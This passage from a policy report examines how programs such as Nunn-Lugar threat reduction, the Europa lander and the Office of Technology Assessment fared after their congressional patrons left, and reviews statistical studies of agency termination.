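Most of this group came from universities and foundations, not from congressional staff. The clearest move from Congress to the program came in 2009, when Kenneth Myers, who had advised Lugar on the staff of the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, became director of the Defense Threat Reduction Agency. This Defense Department agency has managed the program since the agency was created in 1998.

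These appointments made the program less dependent on its patrons for money and knowledge. Woolf credits the Clinton administration with overcoming the reluctance of some officials under the first President Bush and sharply increasing the rate of spending by the mid-1990s. The president also began requesting new money for the program in his budget, so Nunn and Lugar no longer had to persuade Congress to add it. When Nunn retired, Pentagon officials already had much of the knowledge about how the program worked, whereas George Brown never had comparable allies at NASA.

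The new agency gave the program a permanent staff with an interest in its survival. General Thomas Kuenning directed the agency's threat reduction work from 1998 to 2004, through a change of party in the White House.

### The House tries to cut the program

The defense budget was a good place to fund threat reduction because Congress passes a defense authorization almost every year, and a few hundred million dollars is a small part of it. But the yearly bill gave opponents a regular chance to ask why money for American forces should go to Russia.

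The 1994 election gave Republicans control of both chambers, which cost Nunn his chairmanship and put Lugar, a Republican, in the Senate majority. The House Armed Services Committee cut the Nunn-Lugar program's fiscal 1996 request from $371 million to $200 million. The Senate approved the full request, and the two chambers settled on $300 million. A year later the House again approved less than the president wanted, but the Senate added $37 million to his request and the House accepted the Senate's figure. The votes do not show how many colleagues Lugar persuaded, but the program still had Republican support in the Senate after Nunn lost his chairmanship.

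The same Congress also narrowed the program. In 1994, Congress had allowed it to pay for environmental cleanup at former military sites and for housing for discharged officers. The new majority banned both uses and refused more money for a fund that helped convert Soviet defense industries.

Outside Congress, the libertarian Cato Institute's *Nunn-Lugar Act* argued that the program had turned from an emergency measure into a Pentagon bureaucracy, that the urgent need for it had passed, and that projects such as officers' housing did little to stop the spread of nuclear weapons. The complaint about slow progress was fair in the early years. The ban on housing may have helped the program by removing a project that critics could easily attack.

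The program's later results answer much of the criticism. Woolf reported that it had helped to deactivate 768 of the nearly 1,400 intercontinental missiles, 651 of the 940 submarine-launched missiles and 155 of the 162 heavy bombers that the Soviet Union had when it collapsed. An arms control treaty required Russia to reduce its forces, so it would have scrapped some of these weapons without American help, but the work was expensive and its economy was very weak.

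The longest dispute was over a plant at Shchuch'ye in Russia for destroying chemical weapons. The House committee cut the plant's funding for fiscal 1998 and 1999, but the Senate's position prevailed both times. For fiscal 2000 the House won a ban on construction money, though Congress approved the full $475.5 million Clinton had requested for the whole program. The ban continued in fiscal 2001, when Congress also cut the total by $15 million. President George W. Bush then revived the project. His request for fiscal 2004 included $200.3 million for it, nearly 45% of the program's budget.

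From fiscal 1992 to 2012, presidents requested about $8.72 billion for the program and Congress authorized about $8.79 billion. The House delayed and redirected the work but did not reduce the total below what presidents requested, partly because the final bill had to pass both chambers and the Senate usually supported the program.

A legal condition did more immediate harm than some of the cuts. Congress required the president to certify that Russia was eligible for the assistance. When George W. Bush did not certify it, the program could not sign new contracts until Congress allowed him to waive the requirement. The program ended fiscal 2003 with unspent money.

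### The program looks beyond Russia

Lugar's most important work after Nunn's retirement may have been to extend the program beyond the former Soviet Union. The Congressional Research Service's *The Evolution of Cooperative Threat Reduction* (2015) describes how long this took. During debate on the fiscal 2003 defense bill, the Senate approved his amendment to let the program spend up to $50 million in other countries. Bush supported it, but the House objected and negotiators removed it. A year later Congress granted the authority, but only for short-term projects. The administration first used it in 2004, to help Albania destroy chemical weapons.

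Opposition then weakened. In the defense act for fiscal 2008, Congress dropped the restriction to short-term emergencies, added $10 million for work in new regions, and asked the National Academy of Sciences for advice. The Academy recommended a worldwide program in 2009, and the Obama administration adopted the idea. By 2013 the Defense Department was spending roughly as much on threat reduction outside the former Soviet Union as inside it.

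The attacks of September 11, 2001, had made this expansion easier to defend. Supporters could now present the program as a way to keep weapons from terrorists, who were a threat regardless of the condition of the Russian state. Lugar had a proposal ready when the political climate changed, as he and Nunn had in 1991, but this time he also had the president's support.

### Budgets under two patrons, one and none

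The table covers only the Defense Department's program. The figures through 2012 are the amounts Congress authorized, as reported by Woolf. Later figures come from budget documents, so the two parts of the series are not strictly comparable. The Defense Threat Reduction Agency's *Fiscal Year (FY) 2016 Budget Estimates* gives the figures for 2015 and 2016, and OpenOMB's *Cooperative Threat Reduction Account* gives the appropriation for 2022. The figures for 2026 and 2027 are from the Department of War's *Justification for Security Cooperation Program and Activity Funding* (2026). The conversion to 2022 dollars uses the consumer price index and assumes 3% annual inflation after 2024. The last column shows which patrons were in the Senate when Congress considered each budget.

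| Fiscal year | Requested ($ million) | Approved ($ million) | Approved, in 2022 dollars ($ million) | Patrons in the Senate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1992 | 400 | 400 | 834 | Both, Nunn as chair |
| 1993 | 400 | 400 | 810 | Both, Nunn as chair |
| 1994 | 400 | 400 | 790 | Both, Nunn as chair |
| 1995 | 400 | 400 | 768 | Both, Nunn as chair |
| 1996 | 371 | 300 | 560 | Both, Nunn in the minority |
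| 1997 | 328 | 364.9 | 665 | Both, Nunn in the minority |
| 1998 | 382.2 | 382.2 | 686 | Lugar |
| 1999 | 440.4 | 440.4 | 774 | Lugar |
| 2000 | 475.5 | 475.5 | 808 | Lugar |
| 2001 | 458.4 | 443.4 | 733 | Lugar |
| 2002 | 403 | 403 | 656 | Lugar |
| 2003 | 416.7 | 416.7 | 663 | Lugar |
| 2004 | 450.8 | 450.8 | 698 | Lugar |
| 2005 | 409.2 | 409.2 | 613 | Lugar |
| 2006 | 415.5 | 415.5 | 603 | Lugar |
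| 2007 | 372.3 | 372.3 | 525 | Lugar |
| 2008 | 348 | 428.1 | 582 | Lugar |
| 2009 | 414.1 | 434.1 | 592 | Lugar |
| 2010 | 404.1 | 424.1 | 569 | Lugar |
| 2011 | 522.5 | 522.5 | 680 | Lugar |
| 2012 | 508.2 | 508.2 | 648 | Lugar |
| 2015 | – | 365.1 | 451 | Neither |
| 2016 | 358.5 | – | – | Neither |
| 2022 | – | 344.8 | 345 | Neither |
| 2026 | – | 282.8 | About 250 | Neither |
| 2027 | 221.3 | – | – | Neither |

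In 2022 dollars, Congress approved an average of $738 million a year while both Nunn and Lugar were in the Senate and $655 million while only Lugar was. This modest difference is partly due to programs moving between departments. In fiscal 1996 the government transferred responsibility for securing nuclear materials, with a budget of $70 million, to the Energy Department, and responsibility for a $33 million science center in Moscow to the State Department. Total spending on threat reduction rose that year, although the Defense Department's share fell.

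Nunn's retirement did not visibly hurt the program's budget, which grew by more than a fifth after inflation between fiscal 1997, the last one he voted on, and fiscal 2000. Lugar never had Nunn's control over the defense bill, since he served on the Foreign Relations Committee, which he chaired from 2003 to 2007. But by 1997 the administration was requesting the money itself and a sympathetic Senate was defending it, so the program depended less on Lugar than it had on Nunn in 1991.

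Several later declines had more to do with finished projects than with politics. The United States and Russia dropped plans for a second wing of a storage site for nuclear material, which explains much of the reduction in fiscal 2002. The requests for fiscal 2007 and 2008 fell mainly because the Shchuch'ye plant was nearing completion. Congress rejected the fiscal 2008 reduction and added $80 million, much of it to prevent the spread of biological weapons.

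### Did Lugar's defeat or Russia's withdrawal cause the fall?

Lugar lost his party's primary in 2012 and left the Senate the following January. The Obama administration had requested $519.1 million for the program for fiscal 2013. By fiscal 2015 its budget had fallen to $365.1 million, about 30% less than in 2012 after inflation. The order of events suggests that something other than Lugar's departure caused the drop, even though a drop is what one would expect after a program loses its patron.

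In mid-2012 the United States offered Russia a draft extension of the 1992 umbrella agreement. In early October, while Lugar was still a senator, Russian officials indicated that they would let the agreement expire. According to the Congressional Research Service, Russia made this decision because it could now pay for much of the work itself and did not want American contractors inside sensitive military sites. Neither reason depended on whether Lugar stayed in the Senate. The agreement lapsed in June 2013, and the Russian defense ministry stopped taking part in joint projects to dismantle missiles and protect warheads.

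A narrower agreement allowed the Energy Department to continue some work with Russia's civilian nuclear agency. In late 2014, after invading Ukraine, Russia refused further help in securing weapons-grade uranium and plutonium. The House wanted to halt the cooperation until Russian forces left Ukraine, and although the final defense act for fiscal 2015 omitted that condition, spending laws have barred certain nuclear security assistance in Russia since that year, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Energy & Water Development Appropriations for Defense Nuclear Nonproliferation*.

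Much of the original work was finished by then. American and Russian teams had completed their planned security upgrades at warhead storage sites by the end of 2008, and Belarus and Kazakhstan had no strategic weapons left to dismantle. The Defense Threat Reduction Agency's budget for destroying chemical weapons fell from $63 million in fiscal 2014 to $15.7 million in 2015, and the request for 2016 was less than $1 million. That decline was too small to explain the program's loss of funding by itself, but it shows how much a budget can shrink when a large project ends.

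The program still had sponsors after Lugar left. In 2013 Senator Jeanne Shaheen, a New Hampshire Democrat, and Representative Jeff Fortenberry, a Nebraska Republican, introduced bills requiring a strategy for expanding threat reduction in the Middle East and North Africa. Similar provisions appeared in both chambers' defense bills for fiscal 2014. Shaheen and Fortenberry took up the subject quickly, which fits the view that concern about a danger produces new champions.

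Russia's withdrawal and the completion of work therefore explain the budget's fall between 2012 and 2015 better than Lugar's defeat does. They explain the later cuts less well. Between 2015 and 2022 the budget fell only about 6% in cash terms, but nearly a quarter after inflation. By 2026 it had fallen by more than another quarter in real terms. Russia had left the program long before these cuts, and the biological threats that nearly 60% of the fiscal 2016 request was meant to address remained.

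A program that officials still support but nobody in Congress fights for might decline slowly like this, but the decline could also reflect a change in presidential policy. In its fiscal 2027 budget, the administration asks allies to pay more for security and proposes cutting threat reduction by 22% and the whole group of foreign security programs that includes it by 17%. An active patron might have argued for an exception, as Congress did in fiscal 2008, but these budgets don't show that Lugar would have won one.

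### The four outcomes

The program still exists, 35 years after the Nunn-Lugar Act and more than 13 years after Lugar, the last of its two sponsors in office, left the Senate. It no longer does the work in Russia that Congress created it to do, but Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan have no nuclear weapons.

Funding held up well after Nunn's retirement but is now about 70% below its 1992 level in constant dollars. The president did not sign the $282.8 million appropriation for fiscal 2026 until February 3, four months into the fiscal year (Office of Management and Budget, 2026).

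The Nunn-Lugar program's mandate has grown from the collapsing Soviet Union to the whole world. Its current legal basis, the Cooperative Threat Reduction Act, was part of the defense authorization for fiscal 2015, which Congress passed after both Nunn and Lugar had left the Senate. Besides dismantling weapons, the program can now help foreign laboratories secure dangerous germs, but it has far less money for this wider work than it had for the Soviet arsenal.

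Congress continued to hold hearings after Nunn and Lugar each left the Senate. Pentagon officials testified about the program to the House Armed Services Committee in 2003 and 2009 and to the Senate Armed Services Committee in 2004. In April 2013, three months after Lugar left office, a Senate subcommittee questioned the Obama administration about its programs to prevent the spread of weapons.

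## Five other programs before and after their patron left

A patron's departure has a date, so a program's funding and legal status can be compared before and after it. Asteroid surveys, climate research and nuclear threat reduction have histories long enough to make this comparison over decades. The shorter comparisons here give less detail but cover more kinds of program and more ways of losing a patron.

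They also have two weaknesses. First, people write more often about programs that collapsed than about those that carried on. Suppose 100 programs lose their patrons and 20 of them end within five years. If writers later describe 15 of the failures and only five of the survivors, three-quarters of the published cases will be failures, although only a fifth of the programs failed. Second, other changes usually accompany a patron's departure. The election that removes a patron may also change the majority, the committee chairs and the budget.

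Only two of the five cases below concern a catastrophe directly. The other three are a space mission and two bodies that advised legislatures, but they too depended on legislators for attention, legal authority and money.

### Two missions to the same moon

Europa, a moon of Jupiter, may have an ocean under its ice, which makes it one of the more promising places to look for life. In 2014, John Culberson, a Texas Republican, became chair of the House appropriations subcommittee that funds NASA. He wanted two missions: Europa Clipper, a spacecraft that would fly past the moon dozens of times, and a lander that would search its surface for signs of life. He lost his power over both on the same day, so the two missions can be compared.

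From fiscal 2013 to 2019, Congress gave the Europa missions about $2.04 billion, although NASA had asked for only $785 million. *Management of NASA's Europa Mission*, a 2019 audit by NASA's Office of Inspector General, attributes the difference mainly to Culberson. The spending law for fiscal 2019 gave the lander its first dedicated money, $195 million.

Culberson lost his seat in November 2018. Congress passed that spending law in February 2019, but the auditors thought it still largely reflected his influence. Treating the first budget passed after he left as the new Congress's work would therefore misattribute his last success.

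For fiscal 2020 the House proposed no new money for the lander, the American Institute of Physics (AIP) reported. House appropriators said the $195 million would last through 2020 and told NASA to request more for 2021, according to SpaceNews, a trade publication. The House offered nothing for 2021 either, though its bill still directed NASA to launch a lander by 2027, AIP noted. The 2005 asteroid survey law had also set a deadline without funding the work. By February 2021 NASA had no firm plans for a lander, Thomas (2021) reported in *Final FY21 Appropriations*. Engineers have since proposed sending a version of the robot to Enceladus, a moon of Saturn, according to Gizmodo.

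Clipper received $404 million for fiscal 2021. It launched on October 14, 2024, and NASA expects it to swing past Earth on December 3, 2026, and reach Jupiter in April 2030.

Clipper had supporters that the lander lacked. In 2011 the National Research Council, whose surveys of scientists guide NASA's choice of missions, ranked a Europa orbiter second among large planetary missions but did not recommend a lander. NASA formally began developing Clipper in 2015 and had committed about $1 billion to it by September 2018. According to *2018 Midterm Election Results* (Thomas and Ambrose, 2018), the Obama and Trump administrations both supported Clipper but resisted the lander.

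Culberson had helped win some of this support. Dreier (2018), in *When Space Science Becomes a Political Liability*, credits him with a critical role in persuading NASA to adopt Clipper officially. Once NASA itself was requesting the money, the mission no longer needed him, much as threat reduction no longer needed Nunn once presidents included it in their budgets.

The main alternative explanation for the lander's fate is that it was a weak project. In 2017 NASA judged its estimated cost of $3.2 billion too high, and a redesign lowered it only to about $2.7 billion. The auditors considered the 2025 launch date impossible and recommended waiting for Clipper's data. These objections help explain why nobody replaced Culberson as the lander's patron. But most of them were already known when Congress provided the $195 million, so his departure better explains why the money stopped when it did.

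A forecast made the day after the election strengthens this reading, because hindsight could not have shaped it. In *What the 2018 midterms mean for NASA and planetary science*, Casey Dreier (2018) of the Planetary Society, an advocacy group, wrote that Clipper would probably continue without Culberson but that he could hardly see how the lander would. He also expected Clipper to launch in the mid-2020s and thought it had become much less likely to use the Space Launch System, NASA's own heavy rocket. Congress had required that rocket while Culberson was chairman but later relaxed the rule. NASA expected the change to save more than $1.5 billion, and Clipper flew on a commercial Falcon Heavy.

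The effect of Culberson losing his seat cannot be separated from the effect of his losing the chair. Democrats won the House in the same election, so he would have had to give up the subcommittee even if he had been reelected. Thomas and Ambrose thought he might still have been a forceful advocate in the minority. Rohrabacher and Randy Hultgren, another Republican supporter of space science, also lost their seats in that election, so a mission that relied on several patrons from one party would have lost them together.

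Culberson's interest in Europa may have lost him votes. His opponent accused him of neglecting problems on Earth, such as the flooding from Hurricane Harvey. Dreier cautions, however, that many factors contributed to Culberson's defeat.

### A pandemic law that expired

Richard Burr, a North Carolina Republican, was a leading sponsor of the Pandemic and All-Hazards Preparedness Act of 2006. He retired from the Senate in January 2023, and many of the act's provisions expired that September. One would expect this timing if the law had depended on Burr to promote it at each renewal.

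The act gave the Department of Health and Human Services programs and powers for public health emergencies. It covers drugs and vaccines against new threats, the national stockpile of medical supplies, and the teams that provide care after disasters. Congress renewed it in 2013 and 2019, each time changing it in response to recent emergencies, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Pandemic and All-Hazards Preparedness Act* (2025).

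After the 2023 deadline, Congress extended some provisions for short periods, to March 8, 2024, then to the end of that year, and then to September 30, 2025. None of these extensions was the full renewal that public health groups wanted. Reiling (2026), writing for the Global Health Technologies Coalition in March, described the authorization as still lapsed.

Some of the programs continued to receive yearly appropriations after their legal authority expired. Axios' *The expiring programs Congress needs to address* (2024) said this funding made renewal less urgent but left policy changes on hold. Officials could therefore keep buying supplies for the stockpile while Congress failed to update the law in light of COVID-19.

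The subject kept some advocates after Burr left. The Senate health committee drafted the renewal in 2023. In January 2024 the Association of American Medical Colleges (AAMC) and 125 other organizations asked congressional leaders for a five-year renewal, AAMC reported.

Opposition in the House is a stronger explanation than Burr's absence. According to Axios' *Pandemic prep bill falls victim to COVID politics* (2023), members had expected to treat the renewal as a priority because the pandemic had exposed gaps in disease surveillance and medical supplies. But the pandemic had also given the law new opponents. The House Freedom Caucus, a group of conservative Republicans, was suspicious of it, and Chip Roy of Texas worried that a catchall spending bill could give the federal government more power to promote vaccines.

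Other factors added to the delay. In early 2024 Axios blamed a series of government funding deadlines and disagreements over drug shortages. Murphy (2026), in *The Future of PAHPA and National Public Health Preparedness*, pointed to the bill's size.

Burr might have reassured some fellow Republicans, but he would have had little direct influence over House members who distrusted federal vaccine policy. His presence had not guaranteed prompt renewals before. The first renewal came seven years after the original act, and the second came six years after the first. If Congress meant each version to last five years, the term the organizations requested in 2024, both renewals were late. The present lapse is longer and follows a much larger emergency, so his departure may have made it worse, but there is little reason to think it was the main cause.

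### A commission with power over its own creators

In 2001 the Knesset, Israel's parliament, created a Commissioner for Future Generations to tell legislators how their decisions would affect people in the future. The *Knesset Law (Amendment No. 14)* (2001) let the commissioner give opinions on bills, and on regulations that needed a committee's approval, if they would considerably affect future generations. It listed subjects ranging from natural resources and health to demography and technology, and the Knesset's constitution committee could add more.

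The first commissioner, Shlomo Shoham, was a judge who had been the constitution committee's legal adviser, so he already knew how bills moved through the Knesset. According to the World Future Council's *Knesset Paper* (2016), his commission could also initiate bills. It worked for five years and closed in 2006.

Tommy Lapid, who led the Shinui party, probably sponsored the commission, though his role is less certain than those of the patrons in the other cases. His party left the government in December 2004, and he then formed a shadow cabinet that lasted from January 2005 until the 2006 election, according to Wikipedia's *Shadow Cabinet of Tommy Lapid*. The commission continued for at least a year after he lost his influence in government and closed in 2006, when the election also changed much else in Israeli politics.

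Legislators closed the commission because they objected to its cost and felt that it had received "too much authority to interfere in their work", according to the researcher N. Teschner, quoted by FDSD, a foundation that studies democracy and sustainable development. One member complained that the commission did not properly separate facts from moral judgments, and so took over a decision that belonged to elected politicians.

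The complaint about authority had some substance. The World Future Council argues that the commission held an informal veto over legislation, according to NCSDs' *National Commission for Future Generations*. A body that could only publish reports might have annoyed fewer people, but it would also have changed fewer laws. Horn and Shepsle expected this kind of trade-off, although in their account the threat came from a later majority. In Israel, the threat came from the legislature that housed the commission. The commission irritated its members, who could remove it with little risk of protest from future generations.

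The recorded objections were to what the commission did, so a new sponsor would have faced the same complaints. A strong patron might still have persuaded colleagues to narrow the commission's powers instead of closing it.

### An office that closed while its defenders were in Congress

The Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) gave Congress detailed studies of technical questions from 1972 until it closed on September 29, 1995. Unlike the Europa lander, it ended while its best-known champion was still in the House. Amo Houghton, a New York Republican and longtime member of the office's board, belonged to the new majority. He fought for the office to the end and then entered a farewell to its staff in the Congressional Record (Houghton 1995, *In Memoriam*).

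After Republicans won both chambers in the 1994 election, Senate leaders wanted to cut $200 million from the $2.4 billion that Congress spent on itself and its support agencies, according to AIP's *Pessimistic Outlook for Office of Technology Assessment* (1995). Closing the office, which had a budget of $22 million, would supply about a ninth of the cut. Connie Mack, the Florida Republican who chaired the Senate subcommittee for this part of the budget, helped lead the effort. He and his allies argued that other congressional agencies, or private bodies such as the National Academy of Sciences, could do the same work.

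Houghton proposed a compromise that would have cut the office's budget to $15 million and moved the office into the Congressional Research Service. The House voted 228 to 201 to adopt his version of a Democratic amendment, then rejected the amended text 214 to 213. AIP reported that Democrats accused the Republican leadership of ignoring two Democrats who were trying to vote.

The House later reversed itself and approved the $15 million. In the Senate, Ernest Hollings, a South Carolina Democrat, proposed an amendment to save the office, but on July 20 his colleagues voted 54 to 45 to set it aside. Negotiators from the two chambers then dropped the House's compromise, according to *House, Senate Agree to Kill Technology Office* (1995), published by COSSA, an association of social science organizations.

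The office had defenders in both parties and came within one vote of a rescue in the second House ballot, so a shortage of sympathetic members cannot explain this result. Mack chaired the subcommittee that wrote the relevant spending bill in the Senate, while Houghton did not control the bill. This fits Berry and Fowler's finding that a chair has far more influence than an ordinary member.

John Gibbons, who had directed the office for 14 years before becoming President Clinton's science adviser in 1993, thought its neutrality had made it vulnerable. "If you belong to everyone, you belong to no one," he said in an article reproduced in *Technology Assessment and the Work of Congress*. Gibbons had an interest in defending the office's record, but the votes are consistent with his view. Too few of the members who controlled its funding thought its studies worth protecting, although many members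 valued them.

Coalition drift explains the closure better than the loss of a patron does. Political scientist David Lewis, who studied when federal agencies end, also counted the agency among those Congress abolished after Republicans took control, according to The Wilson Quarterly's *Bureaucratic Deaths*.

Later supporters in Congress could not reopen the office. In 2004 Rush Holt, a New Jersey Democrat, proposed restoring some of its capacity and lost by 252 votes to 115. Nextgov's *Congress Says It Doesn't Need a Tech Advisory Office* (2018) reported that amendments to revive the office failed by 236 to 191 in 2017 and by 217 to 195 in 2018. The share of voting members in favor rose from 31% in 2004 to 47% in 2018, but the 2018 vote still divided largely by party. The 2018 proposal asked for $2.5 million, about a ninth of the office's old budget before adjusting for inflation. Rebuilding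 a small office seems much harder than keeping one open, even when more legislators support it.

### A British campaign that stalled early

Lembit Öpik, a Liberal Democrat member of the British Parliament, had a family reason to worry about asteroids. His grandfather, the astronomer Ernst Öpik, had directed the Armagh Observatory in Northern Ireland. In a half-hour House of Commons debate on March 3, 1999, Lembit Öpik warned that an asteroid 1.6 kilometers wide had come within six hours of the Earth the previous August, according to Hansard (1999), the official record of Parliament.

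Öpik belonged to an opposition party, so he could ask ministers to act but had no committee budget to press them with. He wanted a national center at Armagh to coordinate British research. John Battle, the minister who replied, said the government was sympathetic and promised to visit the observatory, according to The Irish Times' *Keeping an eye on asteroids*.

The campaign soon led Lord Sainsbury, the science minister, to set up a task force of three under Harry Atkinson, a former chairman of the European Space Agency's council. Its August 2000 report made 14 recommendations (SpaceNews, *UK Task Force on Near Earth Objects*). In a parliamentary debate on the report (reproduced by SpaceRef), the opening speaker credited Öpik with doing the groundwork and feared that Britain would lose its intellectual lead if the government did not follow up.

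The government then chose Leicester as the site of an information center on near-Earth objects, with support from the Natural History Museum. The center gave the public somewhere to ask about asteroids, but it was much less than a national program to find them.

In September 2003 Lord Tanlaw was still urging the government to carry out the 14 recommendations. He said the "giggle" factor was alive and well, and suggested that ministers pay for the work with money intended for the search for weapons in Iraq, to which other members of the House of Lords responded with cries of "Oh!" (Hansard, 2003).

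Öpik lost his seat in the general election of 2010. The work had stalled more than six years earlier, so his defeat cannot have been the cause. The best explanation is that ministers controlled the money and had other priorities. They may also have felt that Britain could rely on NASA, which was already paying for a search that would warn every country.

Öpik kept campaigning as a public speaker. In *Avoiding Armageddon* he wrote that people understood the danger and knew what to do about it, and that only political will was missing. His career supports the complaint. He obtained a debate, helped bring about an expert report and stayed in office for another decade, but never controlled a budget or won a minister's lasting support.

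### How the five cases compare

Of the five programs, only the Europa lander seems to have lost its funding mainly because its patron left. The pandemic law is weaker evidence that programs depend on their patrons, and the Israeli case is too uncertain to be evidence either way. The technology office closed while its champion was still in Congress, and the British campaign lost momentum while Öpik was still in Parliament.

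| Program | Patron and exit | Before | After | Best rival explanation | Dependence on a patron |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Europa lander | Culberson lost his seat and chair in November 2018 | $195 million for fiscal 2019 | House proposed no new money for 2020 or 2021 | Scientists had not ranked it and NASA had not asked for it | Supported, with Clipper as the contrast |
| US pandemic preparedness law | Burr retired in January 2023 | Renewed in 2013 and 2019 | Many provisions expired in September 2023; authorization still lapsed in March 2026, though some funding continued | Conservative opposition after COVID-19 and disputes over drug shortages | Weakly supported |
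| Israel's Commission for Future Generations | Lapid, probably; his party left the government in December 2004 | Legal powers from 2001 | Closed in 2006 | Legislators resented its cost and powers | Unclear |
| Office of Technology Assessment | No exit; Houghton stayed, but the majority changed in January 1995 | $22 million a year | Closed in September 1995 | New majority wanted to cut Congress's own budget | Not supported |
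| British work on asteroid impacts | Öpik lost his seat in 2010 | Task force report in 2000, then an information center | Had already stalled by 2003 | Ministers controlled the money and had other priorities | Not supported |

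## What statistical studies say about program survival

Unlike case histories, statistical studies can show how often programs end, because they start from a list of everything a government created in a given period. Most of these studies record which party held power while each program existed, but not what happened to the legislators who had fought for it.

### Two counts of how often agencies end

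In *Are Government Organizations Immortal?* (1976), Herbert Kaufman compared lists of the federal agencies that existed in 1923 and in 1973. Of the 421 agencies on the two lists, 27 had ended. In *The Politics of Agency Termination* (2002), Lewis examined 426 agencies created after 1945 and found that 251 (59%, although the article prints 62%) had ended by the close of 1997.

Much of the gap comes from Kaufman's choice of agencies. He compared lists from 1923 and 1973, so, as Lewis points out, he missed many short-lived agencies, such as any founded in 1933 and abolished in 1946. Of his 421 agencies, 246 first appeared on the 1973 list and could not have ended before then. A fairer figure is the share of agencies on the 1923 list that had ended by 1973, which is 27 of 175, or about 15%.

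Kaufman also studied only agencies within cabinet departments, which may last longer than independent ones. Lewis included independent agencies and temporary ones such as the Resolution Trust Corporation, which had a single limited task. Temporary agencies were more likely to end, but leaving them out did not change Lewis's main results.

Definitions explain part of the remaining gap. Lewis counted an agency as ended if it disappeared with all its functions, or if its name, location and functions all changed, even when its staff kept doing some of the old work. An agency can therefore end while much of its program survives. After the 1994 election, Congress closed the Bureau of Mines and ended most of its functions. It also closed the National Biological Service, but most of that agency's staff and work moved to the US Geological Survey.

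The two studies also differ in the yearly rate at which agencies ended. Kaufman's 27 endings among 175 agencies amount to about 0.3% a year. Lewis's agencies existed for a combined 6,550 years and 251 of them ended, which is about 3.8% a year. At Kaufman's rate, 97% of agencies would last a decade, compared with 68% at Lewis's.

### How a hazard model works

A count of survivors can mislead because programs differ in age. A program created in 2001 and still running in 2003 has hardly had time to fail. Researchers therefore study the hazard, the chance that a program ends in a given year if it has lasted until then.

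Lewis used the Cox model, a standard method for finding what raises or lowers the hazard. Each time a program ends, the model compares it with all the others that were still running at the same age. If the programs that end are usually the ones whose supporters have lost seats in Congress, the model links lost seats with a higher hazard. A program still running when the data stop counts as a survivor in every comparison up to its age at that point and is left out of comparisons at older ages.

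In symbols, the hazard of a program at age *t* is

h(t) = h₀(t) × exp(b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + …)

Here h₀(t) is the baseline hazard, which can vary with age in any way. Each *x* is a fact about the program or its political surroundings, and each *b* is a coefficient estimated from the data. A positive coefficient raises the hazard, a negative one lowers it, and a coefficient of zero leaves it unchanged, because exp(0) is 1. The model assumes that each fact multiplies the hazard by the same factor at every age.

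### When the enacting majority loses seats

The most relevant statistical study is *After Enactment* (2010), in which Christopher Berry, Barry Burden and William Howell followed 2,059 domestic programs that the federal government created between 1971 and 2003, 197 of which ended during that period. A program had about a 1% chance of ending in each year of its first decade, and about 15% of programs ended within 20 years. These figures imply that the risk falls with age, to about 0.6% a year in the second decade, since a steady 1% would end nearly 10% of programs in the first.

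Many more programs changed than ended. According to UChicago News' *Harris School professors study the lifespan of legislation*, a young program had a 4% to 5% chance each year of ending or changing into something else. That is close to Lewis's 3.8% for agencies, which suggests his broad definition explains much of the difference between the two studies.

Berry, Burden and Howell's main finding is that a program's hazard of ending varied with whether the party that held the majority when Congress created it later lost or gained seats. The hazard was about twice as high (exp(0.717)) if that party lost 10% of its seats, and fell by about 80% if it gained 10%. A program that had already outlived a more hostile Congress had 0.43 times (exp(−0.84)) the hazard of one that had not.

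The table applies these factors to the imaginary harvest program, starting from a 1% yearly risk. For simplicity, each circumstance lasts the whole decade.

| Circumstance | Hazard multiplied by | Yearly risk | Chance of lasting ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change in seats | 1 | 1% | 90% |
| Enacting majority has lost 10% of its seats | 2.05 | 2.05% | 81% |
| Enacting majority has gained 10% | 0.2 | 0.2% | 98% |
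| Program has outlived a more hostile Congress | 0.43 | 0.43% | 96% |
| Seats lost, but program has outlived a more hostile Congress | 0.88 | 0.88% | 92% |

In the last row, the two effects almost cancel out. A program that has survived one bad Congress can have slightly less than its original risk under a milder one. Even in the worst row, a program has about a four in five chance of lasting the decade.

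Program terminations came in bursts. UChicago News describes one in the first year of Ronald Reagan's presidency, when Republicans had just gained House seats and taken the Senate, and another after conservatives won Congress in the 1990s. When the majority that enacted a program lost 10% of its seats, the growth rate of spending on that program also fell by about 4%. UChicago News wrongly reports this as a 4% fall in the spending itself.

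Berry and Howell think older programs are safer partly because of policy feedback, the growth of groups with a stake in a program. The same pattern could also appear if fragile programs end early and leave the sturdier ones behind. Suppose 10 programs in 100 have a 10% chance of ending each year and the other 90 have no risk. The average risk is 1% at first, but after ten years three or four of the fragile programs are left and the average has fallen below 0.4%, although no program has become safer. A legislator who hopes her program will be secure once it is ten years old is relying on policy feedback.

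Small programs ended more often than large ones, and a new party in the White House had no clear effect.

Berry, Burden and Howell's data leave out military and foreign programs, so they would not cover nuclear threat reduction. The data also link each program to the Congress that enacted it, not to its sponsor. When a majority loses 10% of its seats in an election, some sponsors will be among those who leave, and any damage from their absence will appear in the model as an effect of the change in seats. The study is therefore good evidence for coalition drift, but it cannot show how much of that drift comes from losing individual champions.

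### Presidents and predecessors

Lewis found a larger role for the president. An agency's hazard of termination was about 67% higher when the president's party differed from that of the president in office when the agency began. The hazard roughly doubled when one party held both Congress and the White House, because an agency under threat then had fewer defenders in power. A new majority in the House had little clear effect unless the presidency also switched parties. An agency created while one party held both branches was about 20% less likely to last ten years if the other party later held both.

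The most likely reason Lewis's findings conflict with those of Berry, Burden and Howell is that he studied a different set of organizations. Presidents had created many of the agencies in his data by executive action, and a later president could abolish those without a vote in Congress. Agencies that Congress had created by statute were about half as likely to end. His data also included defense and foreign affairs agencies, over which presidents have more control.

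Kasdin and McCann (2022), in *What drives program terminations for the federal government?*, give some support to both sides. They surveyed current and former budget officials and congressional staff, then tested the answers against the records of the Office of Management and Budget, which prepares the president's budget. The president's budget request and changes in party control of Congress affected whether a program ended, but the office's own ratings of how well programs worked did not seem to.

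Lewis's results and those of the 2010 study also differ on size. Lewis expected large agencies to be harder to close, but found no clear difference based on an agency's budget or whether it had its own line in the federal budget. Both results may be right, since Congress can end a $5 million grant program more easily than the bureau that runs it and a dozen others.

These studies also bear on Moe's argument that politicians protect a new agency by distancing it from their opponents. Lewis reasons that if more than half of agencies end within about fifty years, their structure protects them less than Moe's theory assumes. *Agency Problems and the Politics of Administrative Reorganization*, a study of all Swedish government agencies from 1960 to 2014, argues that governments often reorganize agencies to remove the protections that earlier governments gave them.

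### How much influence a chair adds

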